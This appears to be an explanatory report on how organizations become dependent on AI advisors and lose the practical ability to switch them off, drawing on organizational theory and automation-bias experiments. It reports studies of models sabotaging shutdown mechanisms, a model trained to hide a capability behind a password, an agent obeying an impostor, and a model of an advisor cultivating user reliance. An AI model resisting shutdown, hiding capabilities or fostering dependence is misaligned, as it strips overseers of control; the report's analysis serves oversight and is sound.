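# Institutional dependence on AI advisors and the capacity to switch them off

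## What an organization needs in order to switch off an advisor

An organization is institutionally dependent on an AI advisor when it can no longer do its work, or judge the advice it gets, without that particular system. Its directors may still have the legal right to end the arrangement, and its technicians may still be able to cut the connection within minutes, but the directors dare not give the order because nobody on the staff could take over the work the next morning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that an organization can keep its authority and physical access and still find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

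A hypothetical hospital group with 4,000 staff has used an AI system for six years to recommend weekly rosters, bed allocations and supply purchases. Managers sign what it recommends. The finance director now suspects that the purchasing advice is wasting money, and the contract lets the group cancel with a month's notice. But the wards need new rosters every week, and the planners who used to draw them up have retired or moved on.

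An *advisor* is a person or AI system, such as a chief engineer or a king's minister, whose recommendations an organization acts on while others keep the formal right to decide. *Overruling* means rejecting one piece of advice while keeping the advisor, as when a ward manager throws out a roster and writes another. *Removal* ends the advisor's role, which for an AI system means switching it off or withdrawing it from use, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's model Claude. An organization that can overrule an advisor may still be unable to remove it. For example, a manager may overrule a hospital's AI system every week and still have no way of running the hospital without it.

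### The five requirements

To switch off an advisor, an organization needs the right to order the removal, the technical means to carry it out, evidence that it is needed, a fallback, and the ability to absorb the resulting losses. An organization can lack any one of these and still have the other four. Slightly different versions of the hospital group's situation can illustrate each gap.

Suppose a regional health authority signed the contract on behalf of all its hospitals. Only the authority can then end the arrangement, even if the hospital group's directors have proof of bad advice, a trained team ready to take over and money in reserve. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems already in operation, calls the missing element "interruption authority", which covers who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection.

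Most people picture the technical means when they hear "kill switch", and some lawmakers have made such means a legal requirement. Perez notes that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure. However, a button stops only the machinery it controls. If the hospital group closes its own account but two suppliers keep using the same system through theirs, and pass on its recommendations in their own software, the group will still receive the advice. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of.

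Evidence is harder to define. Perez asks what signal is enough to justify a stop and whose knowledge counts in reading that signal. Suppose the hospital group's purchasing bill has risen by 9% in a year. If no one on the staff knows the supply market well enough to tell whether the advice or the market caused the increase, the directors can switch the advisor off but have no grounds for doing so. An AI system can make this worse because it may produce much of the record people would use to judge it. In one experiment Perez cites, researchers trained a model to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a secret password.

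A fallback is a way of doing the work without the advisor that the organization keeps in working order. Six-year-old written procedures do not qualify if they refer to a spreadsheet that nobody can open. Another AI system might qualify, but one built on the same underlying model could fail in the same way at the same time, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki want fallback capacity to be sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant for. In September 2026, Scribner (2026) reported on efforts to build shutdown mechanisms in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In October, McEachran (2026) warned in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a kill switch could disrupt daily operations worldwide and that organizations must have a plan for a shutdown.

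The group may have all of this and still be unable to afford to switch the advisor off. For example, an agency might be able to supply planners, but they would need four months to learn the wards, and their fees would exhaust the group's reserves in six weeks. Removing the advisor might well save money over five years, but the group would be bankrupt long before then.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a similar list. They say the capacity to intervene depends on whether people can locate, observe and isolate the harmful process, whether anyone has effective authority to act, how heavily important functions depend on the system, and how much independent fallback exists. They give no formula for combining these factors, which seems right because the factors affect one another. For example, a good fallback makes removal less disruptive, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

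Little is known about how often each requirement is missing. The closest thing to a count comes from Perez, who had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis. Where a stop was possible in principle, the usual obstacle in cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores was that somebody could have intervened but no one had clear legal authority to. The capacity to stop was mostly missing for vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or autonomously. These results mainly concern the right and the means, and much less the fallbacks and costs. A database of harms is also unlikely to capture organizations that quietly kept a system because they could not manage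 without it.

An organization can meet all five requirements and still fail to switch off an advisor because no one acts. Perez recounts the death of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026 and caught his clothing in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and a transit employee finally stopped the escalator. Anyone present could see the danger and had the right to press the marked stop button. Dependence played no part in the delay, since a staircase ran alongside and stopping the escalator would have caused almost no disruption.

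### The removal threshold

The cost of removal and the strength of the evidence fit together in a simple calculation. Suppose that the advisor, if it stays, will cause a harm of size L with probability p. Removing it costs C, in the same units, where C covers everything the organization loses by the removal, both during the transition and afterwards. Removal then avoids an expected loss of p × L, and it pays when

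p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

The *removal threshold* is the probability of serious harm above which removing the advisor is worthwhile. It equals C / L, where C is the cost of removal and L is the loss if the harm occurs. Suppose L is 100. If removal costs 5, it is worthwhile once the probability of harm passes 5%. If removal costs 40, the threshold is 40%, so the directors should keep the advisor even when the probability of harm is 35%. If removal costs more than 100, the threshold exceeds 100%, and no evidence of harm could make removal worthwhile.

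The strength of evidence needed grows much faster than the cost. The usual measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the advisor is going to cause the harm than if it is not. The figures below show the ratio needed to justify switching off the advisor to a director who initially puts the chance of harm at 1%. They are again illustrative, with L = 100.

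| Removal cost C | Removal threshold | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | about 5 |
| 40 | 40% | 66 |
| 90 | 90% | 891 |
| 120 | above 100% | no evidence suffices |

If the cost of switching off the advisor rises eightfold, from 5 to 40, the organization needs evidence almost thirteen times as strong to justify doing so. A worrying audit might be enough at the lower cost, but the higher cost requires something close to proof. An organization that depends on the advisor has to find that proof while its own ability to assess the advice is probably getting worse.

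The formula assumes that removal prevents the whole harm, which is often untrue. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that once people have acted on harmful outputs, stopping the source may prevent further damage without undoing the earlier damage. If removal prevents only a share s of the harm, the threshold becomes C / (s × L). With a cost of 40 and a total harm of 100, half of it already done, the threshold is 80%. L also depends on whose harm is counted. If 70 of the 100 would fall on patients and insurers and only 30 on the hospital group, a group that counts only its own losses will never pay 40 to prevent the harm, although removal would benefit all the parties combined at any probability above 40%.

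Dependence raises C, the cost of removal, but it doesn't necessarily raise the threshold, because an advisor with a larger role can usually do more damage, which raises L as well. The threshold goes up only if the cost of removal grows faster than the harm at stake. Even when removal is worth its cost, the organization may be unable to afford it, as would happen to the hospital group with six weeks of reserves.

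### Systems that accept shutdown

This arithmetic does not depend on how the advisor responds to a shutdown order. That makes the problem different from a better-known one in AI safety, which is how to design systems that let people switch them off. Continuing to run helps achieve almost any goal, so a capable system pursuing a goal may act to prevent its own shutdown. In the largest experiment that Perez reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

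Researchers staged those situations, and Perez notes that they show such behavior is possible, not that it is common. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest for any misaligned behavior tested. He also reports the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

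Of the five requirements, this research mainly addresses the technical means, and partly evidence, since a system that resists shutdown may also mislead the people watching it. Even if engineers solve the problem completely and the hospital group's system stops the moment a director asks it to, the rosters will still need to be written. If removing an obedient system would do more harm than the system itself could, it will stay in place just as surely as one that resists shutdown. The two problems can also compound each other, because a system that would resist removal has no need to if its owners depend on it too much to try. Sienicki and Sienicki connect this kind of dependence with gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of people's ability to take back what they have delegated.

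### Reliance on AI advice by late 2026

The most prominent AI advisor in government is the United Arab Emirates' National Artificial Intelligence System. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that it would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). The Abu Dhabi Media Office's undated page *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it as an advisory member on all federal, ministerial and government company boards.

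On September 2, 2026, the UAE Cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Advisor made up of 32 specialized AI advisors. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before the Cabinet and present recommendations, and the system follows up on decisions with ministers 24 hours a day. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with AI support. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) confirms the launch. The official statement does not mention the advisory seat announced in 2025, so it is unclear whether the new system fulfills that plan or replaces it. Two weeks later, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting with an AI platform of its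 own, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

These announcements show that the Cabinet uses the Advisor, but not that it depends on it. The Cabinet managed without the Advisor in August and could presumably have done so in October. However, the official statement contains nothing on how ministers would work if they had to switch it off, and that question will get harder each year because the system also helps to issue decisions.

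Software work at the leading AI companies has gone further. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs largely on its own, counts as an advisor if an engineer has the right to accept or reject its changes. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to the chief executive in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The share is much lower at other firms. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* puts it at about 30% of merged code in the first quarter of 2026, based on developers' own estimates at more than 500 organizations.

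Anthropic has also published a figure that comes closer than shares of code to measuring what an organization would lose by removing AI. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as with no AI. Taken at face value, that means they would lose three quarters of their output if every AI model vanished. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, worked instead from the volume of code and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, which would put the loss above half. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that colleagues disagree. Switching to a rival's model would reduce output far less than giving up AI, so either figure is closer to an upper limit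 on the loss from removing one particular system than to an estimate of it.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. A company that removed Claude would therefore lose one of its ways to inspect the code Claude had already written.

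## Why being hard to replace gives an advisor power

When removing an advisor would be expensive, whoever controls the advice can demand a lot before removal becomes cheaper than agreeing. If the hospital group would lose 40 by switching off its AI system, the supplier can raise its fees by 30 and the directors will still pay. A chief engineer in the same position might ask for a higher salary, or might simply get his way more often. Sociologists and economists have tried to explain this kind of power since the early twentieth century, mostly by studying governments, factories and company boards. Their theories are about people, and some parts fit an AI system much better than others.

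### The amateur and the expert

In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Weber compared a political master dealing with trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert. He thought this was true of every kind of master, including an absolute monarch, an elected president, a parliament and a whole people with the right to remove officials. For example, when Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber's theory of bureaucracy was published in 1921/22, after his death (Sager and Rosser, *Weberian Bureaucracy*, 2021).

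Weber thought an absolute monarch was in some ways weaker than a constitutional king, because he learned about his country only from the officials he was trying to control, while a constitutional king also learned from public criticism. Officials protected their advantage by keeping what they knew secret, and they preferred a badly informed parliament. Rulers responded by setting up councils in which several experts had to argue in front of them, so that each kept the others in check.

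An AI advisor can easily meet Weber's main condition, that the expert knows much more than the master. It can compare thousands of supply contracts in the time a finance director needs to read one. Even if nobody keeps anything secret, the calculation behind a recommendation may be too long or too obscure for the director to follow. The director can easily put the same question to several AI systems, as a modern equivalent of Weber's councils, but the systems may all make the same mistake if they learned from similar data.

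Weber thought that being indispensable was not enough to give anyone power. Slaves were indispensable in economies where free people shunned work, yet they were not powerful. He also argued that a monarch could easily replace an awkward official because plenty of others were waiting for promotion, but that if the whole bureaucracy stopped working, improvised replacements could hardly control the resulting chaos.

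An organization can depend on AI in this second way, as Anthropic's researchers seem to. It might be able to replace one supplier's system with another's in a few weeks, but stop functioning if it had none. Such dependence can be very deep without giving much power to any one system or supplier.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, explained why alternatives make so much difference. The American sociologist argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person, so it makes no sense to call someone powerful without adding over whom. His basic equation is

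power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls as it becomes easier and less costly for B to get it elsewhere. Suppose the hospital group could move to another supplier at a cost of 2, in the same units as before. Its present supplier can then impose demands that cost the group up to about 2 before the group would do better to leave. If the only alternative is to rebuild the planning department at a cost of 40, that limit rises to about 40, even though the AI system and its advice are the same.

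*Substitutability* is how easily someone or something else could do the advisor's work. It can affect the advisor's power more than the importance of the work does. Emerson asked whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its center fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find. He thought scarcity was the decisive factor.

This kind of power can appear without anyone seeking it. Emerson imagined two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with, so they take turns. A third child moves into the neighborhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now needs B less, so B gives in more often, and A slowly comes to dominate B, though neither may understand what is happening. Emerson also defined power as the resistance A could overcome if A tried, so A can have power without using it. Similarly, even if a hospital's AI system never demands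 anything, its supplier may have considerable power that nobody notices until the contract comes up for renewal.

An institution and its human advisor usually depend on each other. A chief engineer wants a salary, a good reputation and perhaps a seat on the board, all of which give the directors some hold over her. A hospital group's AI rostering system presumably wants nothing that the group could withhold. The system's supplier wants the group's money, but how badly depends on how many other customers it has. A group that provides a tenth of the supplier's revenue can bargain, while one of ten thousand customers will probably have to accept the standard terms.

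Emerson described four changes that make an unequal relationship more equal. The weaker side can want less or find alternatives. The stronger side can come to value the relationship more, often because the weaker side gives it status, or it can lose its own alternatives because the weaker parties join forces. Granting a title, which might win over a minister, will have no effect on software. Joining forces is more promising, because a supplier that can manage without one hospital group may not be able to manage without forty that negotiate together.

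Emerson kept these changes separate from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side adjusts its values so that giving in hurts less. A ward manager who used to object to split shifts might decide that they are not so bad. The complaints stop, but the group is as dependent as before. In experiments that Emerson reports, people conformed less to a group when other groups accepted them. That fits his equation, but findings from small groups may not apply to hospitals and software suppliers, and he did not specify exactly how want and availability combine.

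### Repairing machines and coping with uncertainty

The best-known case of workers gaining power by being hard to replace comes from French state tobacco factories, which the sociologist Michel Crozier studied for *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Rules settled almost everything, from job assignments to promotion, so managers and workers had little to bargain over. The main exception was machine breakdowns, which no rule could schedule and only the maintenance workers could repair. Operators depended on them because a long stoppage disrupted their work and could mean making up lost time. Supervisors didn't know enough about the machines to tell whether a repair was taking too long.

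The maintenance workers took care to remain hard to replace. Drawings and repair instructions had disappeared from the factories, newcomers learned the trade by word of mouth, and operators were not allowed to tinker with their own machines. The maintenance workers formally ranked below the supervisors, but the supervisors could not give them orders about repairs, which mattered most. Crozier argued that members of an organization are "autonomous actors, each one with his own personal strategy", and the maintenance workers are an example.

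Managers can use repairs in the same way. Cynthia Colmellere describes an industrial workshop where managers tried to use the repair of a machine to restore their authority, which put the repair at risk.

Crozier's case fits the people around an AI system better than the system itself. The hospital group's software runs smoothly most weeks, until an update changes how it counts night shifts. If only two engineers at the supplier understand how the group's rules are set up, they are in the same position as the maintenance workers. The AI system has no obvious reason to hide how the setup works. It may even weaken the engineers' position, since staff can ask it to document the setup, though staff would need some way to check the documentation.

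David Hickson and four colleagues at the University of Alberta turned Crozier's idea into a general theory. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, looked for the sources of power in the division of labor, and compared departments where earlier writers had compared individuals. In their theory, a department gains power from a combination of three things:

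- It copes with uncertainty, which means dealing with unpredictable events so that other departments can carry on with their work.
- It is hard to substitute.
- It is central, because many other departments depend on its work or because the organization would quickly feel the loss if it stopped.

A department that is hard to replace has little power if nobody urgently needs what it does. If only one archivist can read the hospital group's records from the 1950s, she is very hard to replace, but she won't get much say over the budget.

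The team needed organizations similar enough to compare. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalls that they chose small breweries and then packaging factories, because each had the same easily understood set of departments. They collected data using several methods. Bob Hinings and colleagues published the test in 1974 as *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power*. Power was associated with all three conditions, but coping with uncertainty predicted it best, ahead of being hard to replace.

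Evidence from the breweries and packaging factories supports the theory, but the sites were few and similar. Comparing departments also leaves some doubt about cause and effect, since a powerful department may be able to make itself hard to replace. The evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version of the theory. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that the theory was still open to an earlier criticism of such work, that it neglects how power operates inside organizations.

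The hospital group's AI system is central, because the wards would feel its absence within a week, and hard to replace, because the planners have gone. Whether it also copes with uncertainty depends on how unusual events are handled. If ward managers put the software aside and improvise during a flood or a strike, they keep the power that comes from handling exceptions. They lose that power if the system becomes so good at exceptions that they phone the supplier before they phone each other.

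### Formal and real authority

A director can keep the right to decide and still have very little influence over what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. They follow Weber in tracing the difference to who has the information, and they model it mathematically.

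In their model, a superior and a subordinate each look into several possible projects that seem identical at first. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, which depends on how much effort she puts into checking. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. The subordinate finds out with probability e. If he knows and she doesn't, he recommends his own favorite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could be much worse. He therefore has real authority with probability

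(1 − E) × e.

If neither the superior nor the subordinate finds out, nothing happens. The table shows what happens in 100 decisions as the superior checks less, assuming the subordinate is informed 90% of the time (e = 0.9).

| Outcome in 100 decisions | E = 0.6 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The superior is informed and decides | 60 | 10 |
| The subordinate has real authority | 36 | 81 |
| Neither is informed | 4 | 9 |
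| Both are informed | 54 | 9 |

The subordinate's real authority rises from 0.36 to 0.81 without any change in the rules. The last row, which overlaps with the first, counts the decisions in which formal authority makes a difference, because both sides know what is at stake and the superior can insist on her own choice. The number of these decisions falls from 54 to 9.

The superior may have good reasons for checking less. Suppose her favorite project is worth 100 to her, the subordinate's favorite is worth 80 to her on average, and he is informed 90% of the time. If she never checks, she can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72, so checking can add at most 28. Now suppose the subordinate improves until he is informed 99% of the time and his favorite is worth 95 to her. Without checking she can expect about 94, so checking can add only about 6. The better the advisor gets, and the closer his aims are to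 hers, the less reason she has to spend time checking his work. Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior checks less when she has many subordinates or little time. All of these reasons apply to a manager who has to approve forty AI recommendations in a morning.

However, the model takes as given how well the two sides' aims match. A real superior has to find this out, and the obvious way is to compare the advice with what she has learned herself. Suppose the advisor's favorite differs from hers in one case out of five. In the left-hand column she can make 54 comparisons and will notice about 11 disagreements. In the right-hand column she can make 9 and will notice about 2, which she could easily put down to bad luck or her own mistakes. By checking less, she gives up influence over today's decisions and also fails to collect the evidence she would need to show that the advisor had passed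 the removal threshold.

The model's assumption that doing nothing causes no loss is also too optimistic for an organization that depends on its advisor. Under that assumption, a superior would not approve a recommendation that she expected to do harm. But a hospital must have a roster. If a suspect roster would cost 5 in overtime and having no roster would cost 50 in canceled operations, the manager will sign it even if she is fairly sure it is bad.

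Aghion and Tirole also find a benefit in leaving a subordinate alone. A subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less work into his proposals, so e rises when E falls, and holding e at 0.9 understates the shift in real authority. They conclude that the best-run organizations keep superiors somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded boss cannot interfere much. This argument is much weaker for an AI advisor. Software does not normally try less hard after a manager rejects its suggestions, so an organization that stops checking it loses control and gets little extra effort in return. The supplier might invest less in a product whose advice its customers keep rejecting, but one skeptical hospital is unlikely to change the supplier's plans.

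### Projects that only one manager can run

The maintenance workers in the tobacco factories protected a position they already had, but managers can use the company's money to make themselves hard to replace. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes managers who steer their companies into projects that they can run better than anyone else. *Entrenchment* means becoming hard to replace in this way, whether or not the project is good for the company.

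Suppose a company is worth 10 under its present manager and would be worth 10 under a replacement, before paying either of them. The owners can fire the manager at no loss, so he can't ask for much. He then persuades the board to put the company's spare cash into a complicated plant that suits his skills. The plant is a bad investment, and the company is now worth 9 under him and only 6 under a replacement. He can take up to 3 in extra pay or perks before the owners would do better to fire him. If he takes all of it, they are left with 6, which is 4 less than they started with. The bad investment wasted 1 of that 4, and the manager took the other 3.

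The model has a simple formula for this. Let B(I) be what an investment of size I earns per unit of managerial ability. The gap between the company's earnings under the manager and under a replacement is then

(manager's ability − replacement's ability) × B(I).

The cost of the investment does not affect the gap, because the company has already spent the money and cannot get it back by changing managers. A larger investment therefore widens the gap as long as it earns anything extra, even if the extra earnings don't cover the extra cost. A manager who owns few shares bears little of that cost, so he has a reason to keep investing after the owners would stop. Shleifer and Vishny assume that he gets only part of any increase in the gap, so the 3 in the example is an upper limit on his gain.

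The investment has to be hard to undo. Hiring more workers does little to protect the manager's job because his successor can fire them, but building a specialized plant that would sell only at a large loss protects it well. The board also has to allow the investment, usually because it can't judge the project in advance. The same logic applies to employees far below the top of a company. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a secretary who designs a filing system so that nobody else can work it out.

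They cite evidence that companies often lose market value when they announce an acquisition, which fits the theory. But they admit it would be extremely difficult to rule out the simpler explanation that managers choose these projects because they enjoy them.

An organization that adopts an AI advisor often makes the kind of investment the model depends on. The hospital group reorganizes its stock codes, retrains its staff and rewrites its approval forms around one system, and it cannot recover the money it spent on this if it leaves. But the model also depends on a large gap in value between the present advisor and its replacement, and that gap may be missing. A new manager might need years to understand a complicated plant, while a rival AI system might read the present system's files in an afternoon. If the rival could run the hospital group's arrangements at a value of 8.5, compared with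 9 for the present system, the most anyone could extract would be 0.5. The gap will stay large if the supplier keeps the data in a format that other systems cannot read, or if the contract does not let the group take its records away.

### Who ends up with the power

The managers in Shleifer and Vishny's model deliberately make themselves hard to replace, as did Crozier's maintenance workers. An AI advisor can become just as hard to replace without anyone intending it, just as child A in Emerson's example can have power over B without wanting to dominate B. If the advisor does its work well for six years, directors see no reason to replace the planners who retire. Each of these decisions may be sensible by itself.

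A supplier does have a motive to make customers dependent. It may charge little at first, when customers can still choose among several systems, and raise the price once leaving has become expensive. It may also profit from dependence it did nothing to create, if its customers' staff would have lost their old skills anyway. The two cases are much the same for the hospital group, because the price it has to pay depends on how expensive it would be to leave, not on how that came about.

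This power can also pass to someone else. Weber observed that a well-organized civil service keeps working after an enemy occupies the country, and that the enemy only needs to replace the top officials. Bismarck spent years making his ministers dependent on him, and was surprised to find that they carried on without him after he left office. Human officials can resign or delay their work. An AI system that follows its operator's instructions might do neither, so a company that buys the supplier, or a government that can give the supplier orders, also acquires whatever power the hospital group's dependence provides.

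## How following advice becomes a habit and overruling becomes rare

A ward manager in the hypothetical hospital group gets a new roster from the AI system every week. When the system was new, ten rosters in every hundred contained a serious mistake, such as a night shift with no senior nurse, and she caught eight of the ten by checking. The system has since improved, and only two rosters in a hundred contain one. Like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, she has less to gain from checking a better advisor, so she now signs each roster without checking it.

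Two bad rosters in every hundred get past her, the same as when she was checking them. The better software has saved her a lot of time, but the ward is no safer. If an update makes the system worse again, she will learn only of the mistakes that cause visible trouble.

The problem will not show up in her record of overruling either. If she overruled 8% of rosters in the first year and none in the sixth, the system may have become flawless or she may have stopped checking them. No one can tell which without knowing how often the advice was wrong. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors in the advice.

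### Automation bias and complacency

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), such as by signing a roster with no senior nurse. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission), as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs.

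*Complacency* means watching a system less closely because it has worked well so far. A manager's complacency may do no harm for months, until the system makes a mistake. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 argument that complacency and automation bias both come from how people divide their attention. Watching a system that is nearly always right leaves a manager with less attention for the patients and staff who need it.

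Reliable advice can make people worse at catching errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

Effort also affects how often people overrule advice. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Explaining the advice helps mainly when checking it is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A ward manager can compare a roster with the staff list in minutes, but checking a forecast of next year's demand for surgical gloves may take as long as making one.

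Frequent requests for approval also make people less careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents approve so many steps that they stop paying close attention. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

### How often people overrule wrong advice

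*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from that record and how much from trust they already had.

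Training in the use of AI does not stop people from sometimes following its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with bad advice.

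In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people who could consult an AI system while solving problems. Orland reports in *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that across 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Shaw and Nave found that faulty advice still reduced accuracy when they paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback on each one. Using the AI also made people more confident, even after errors.

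Kahn and colleagues found much lower rates. They asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age, who had also attended university. Participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The analysis of errors covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets changed an estimated 8.3% of their answers to match it, and the public changed 18.2%. Military training may explain the difference, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience with AI.

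The rates differ so much partly because the experiments measure different things. Kahn and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and the measure counts only people who then switched to a wrong answer. A review cited by *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recommends a similar measure, the rate at which people give up a correct judgment for wrong output. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the AI before forming a view. A manager who opens a finished roster is in a similar position, so the higher rates may better predict her behavior.

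Feedback can make a large difference to whether people follow an AI's advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants argued for the correct answer in each of the early conversations, and others argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the assistants with a good record 67% of the time and those with a bad record 21% of the time. Without feedback, the assistants that had always been wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for those that had always been right.

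These participants relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw it make mistakes. A new employee may therefore start with the habit that took the ward manager years to form. Many organizations also get little feedback on the advice they follow. If the hospital group follows the system's advice and buys from one supplier, nobody finds out what the other supplier would have delivered.

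Some researchers have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. The radiologists and physicians were experts, but they were not treating real patients, and the researchers planted errors in 30% and 50% of the cases. It is much less clear how often professionals overrule a system that is wrong once in a hundred times.

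### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes research in which professional forecasters gave less weight to algorithmic advice than laypeople did, and made less accurate forecasts as a result. Experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

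Rejecting correct advice can be just as dangerous as accepting bad advice. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The researchers report that in their own experiment, both cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. That figure almost certainly overstates the problem, because it counts everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, which seems to include people whose answer was already right. The researchers acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching.

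A high rate of overruling therefore does not prove that oversight is good. If the hospital group told its managers to reject 5% of rosters, and only 2% contained mistakes, most of the rejected rosters would be sound.

### Oberman's model of cultivated reliance

The ward manager came to rely on the system because it was good. An advisor could also build reliance because it benefits from being relied on. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) analyzes this possibility mathematically for an AI system that can only give advice. Many people would consider such a system safe because the user is always free to ignore it.

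In the model, ε is the share of the user's behavior that follows the advice. If ε is 0.3, the user does what the advisor recommends 30% of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each message, the share changes according to the rule

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how strongly the message builds it. The factor 1 − ε makes each message add less as reliance approaches 100%. If reliance doesn't fade and η is 0.01, one message raises ε from 0 to 1%, but a user who already follows half the advice moves only from 50% to 50.5%.

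In each round the advisor can either *answer*, giving the most helpful response and building no reliance, or *cultivate*, sending a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. For example, a rostering system could answer by listing the three shifts most likely to cause trouble, or cultivate by assuring the manager that it has already considered everything and she can sign with confidence.

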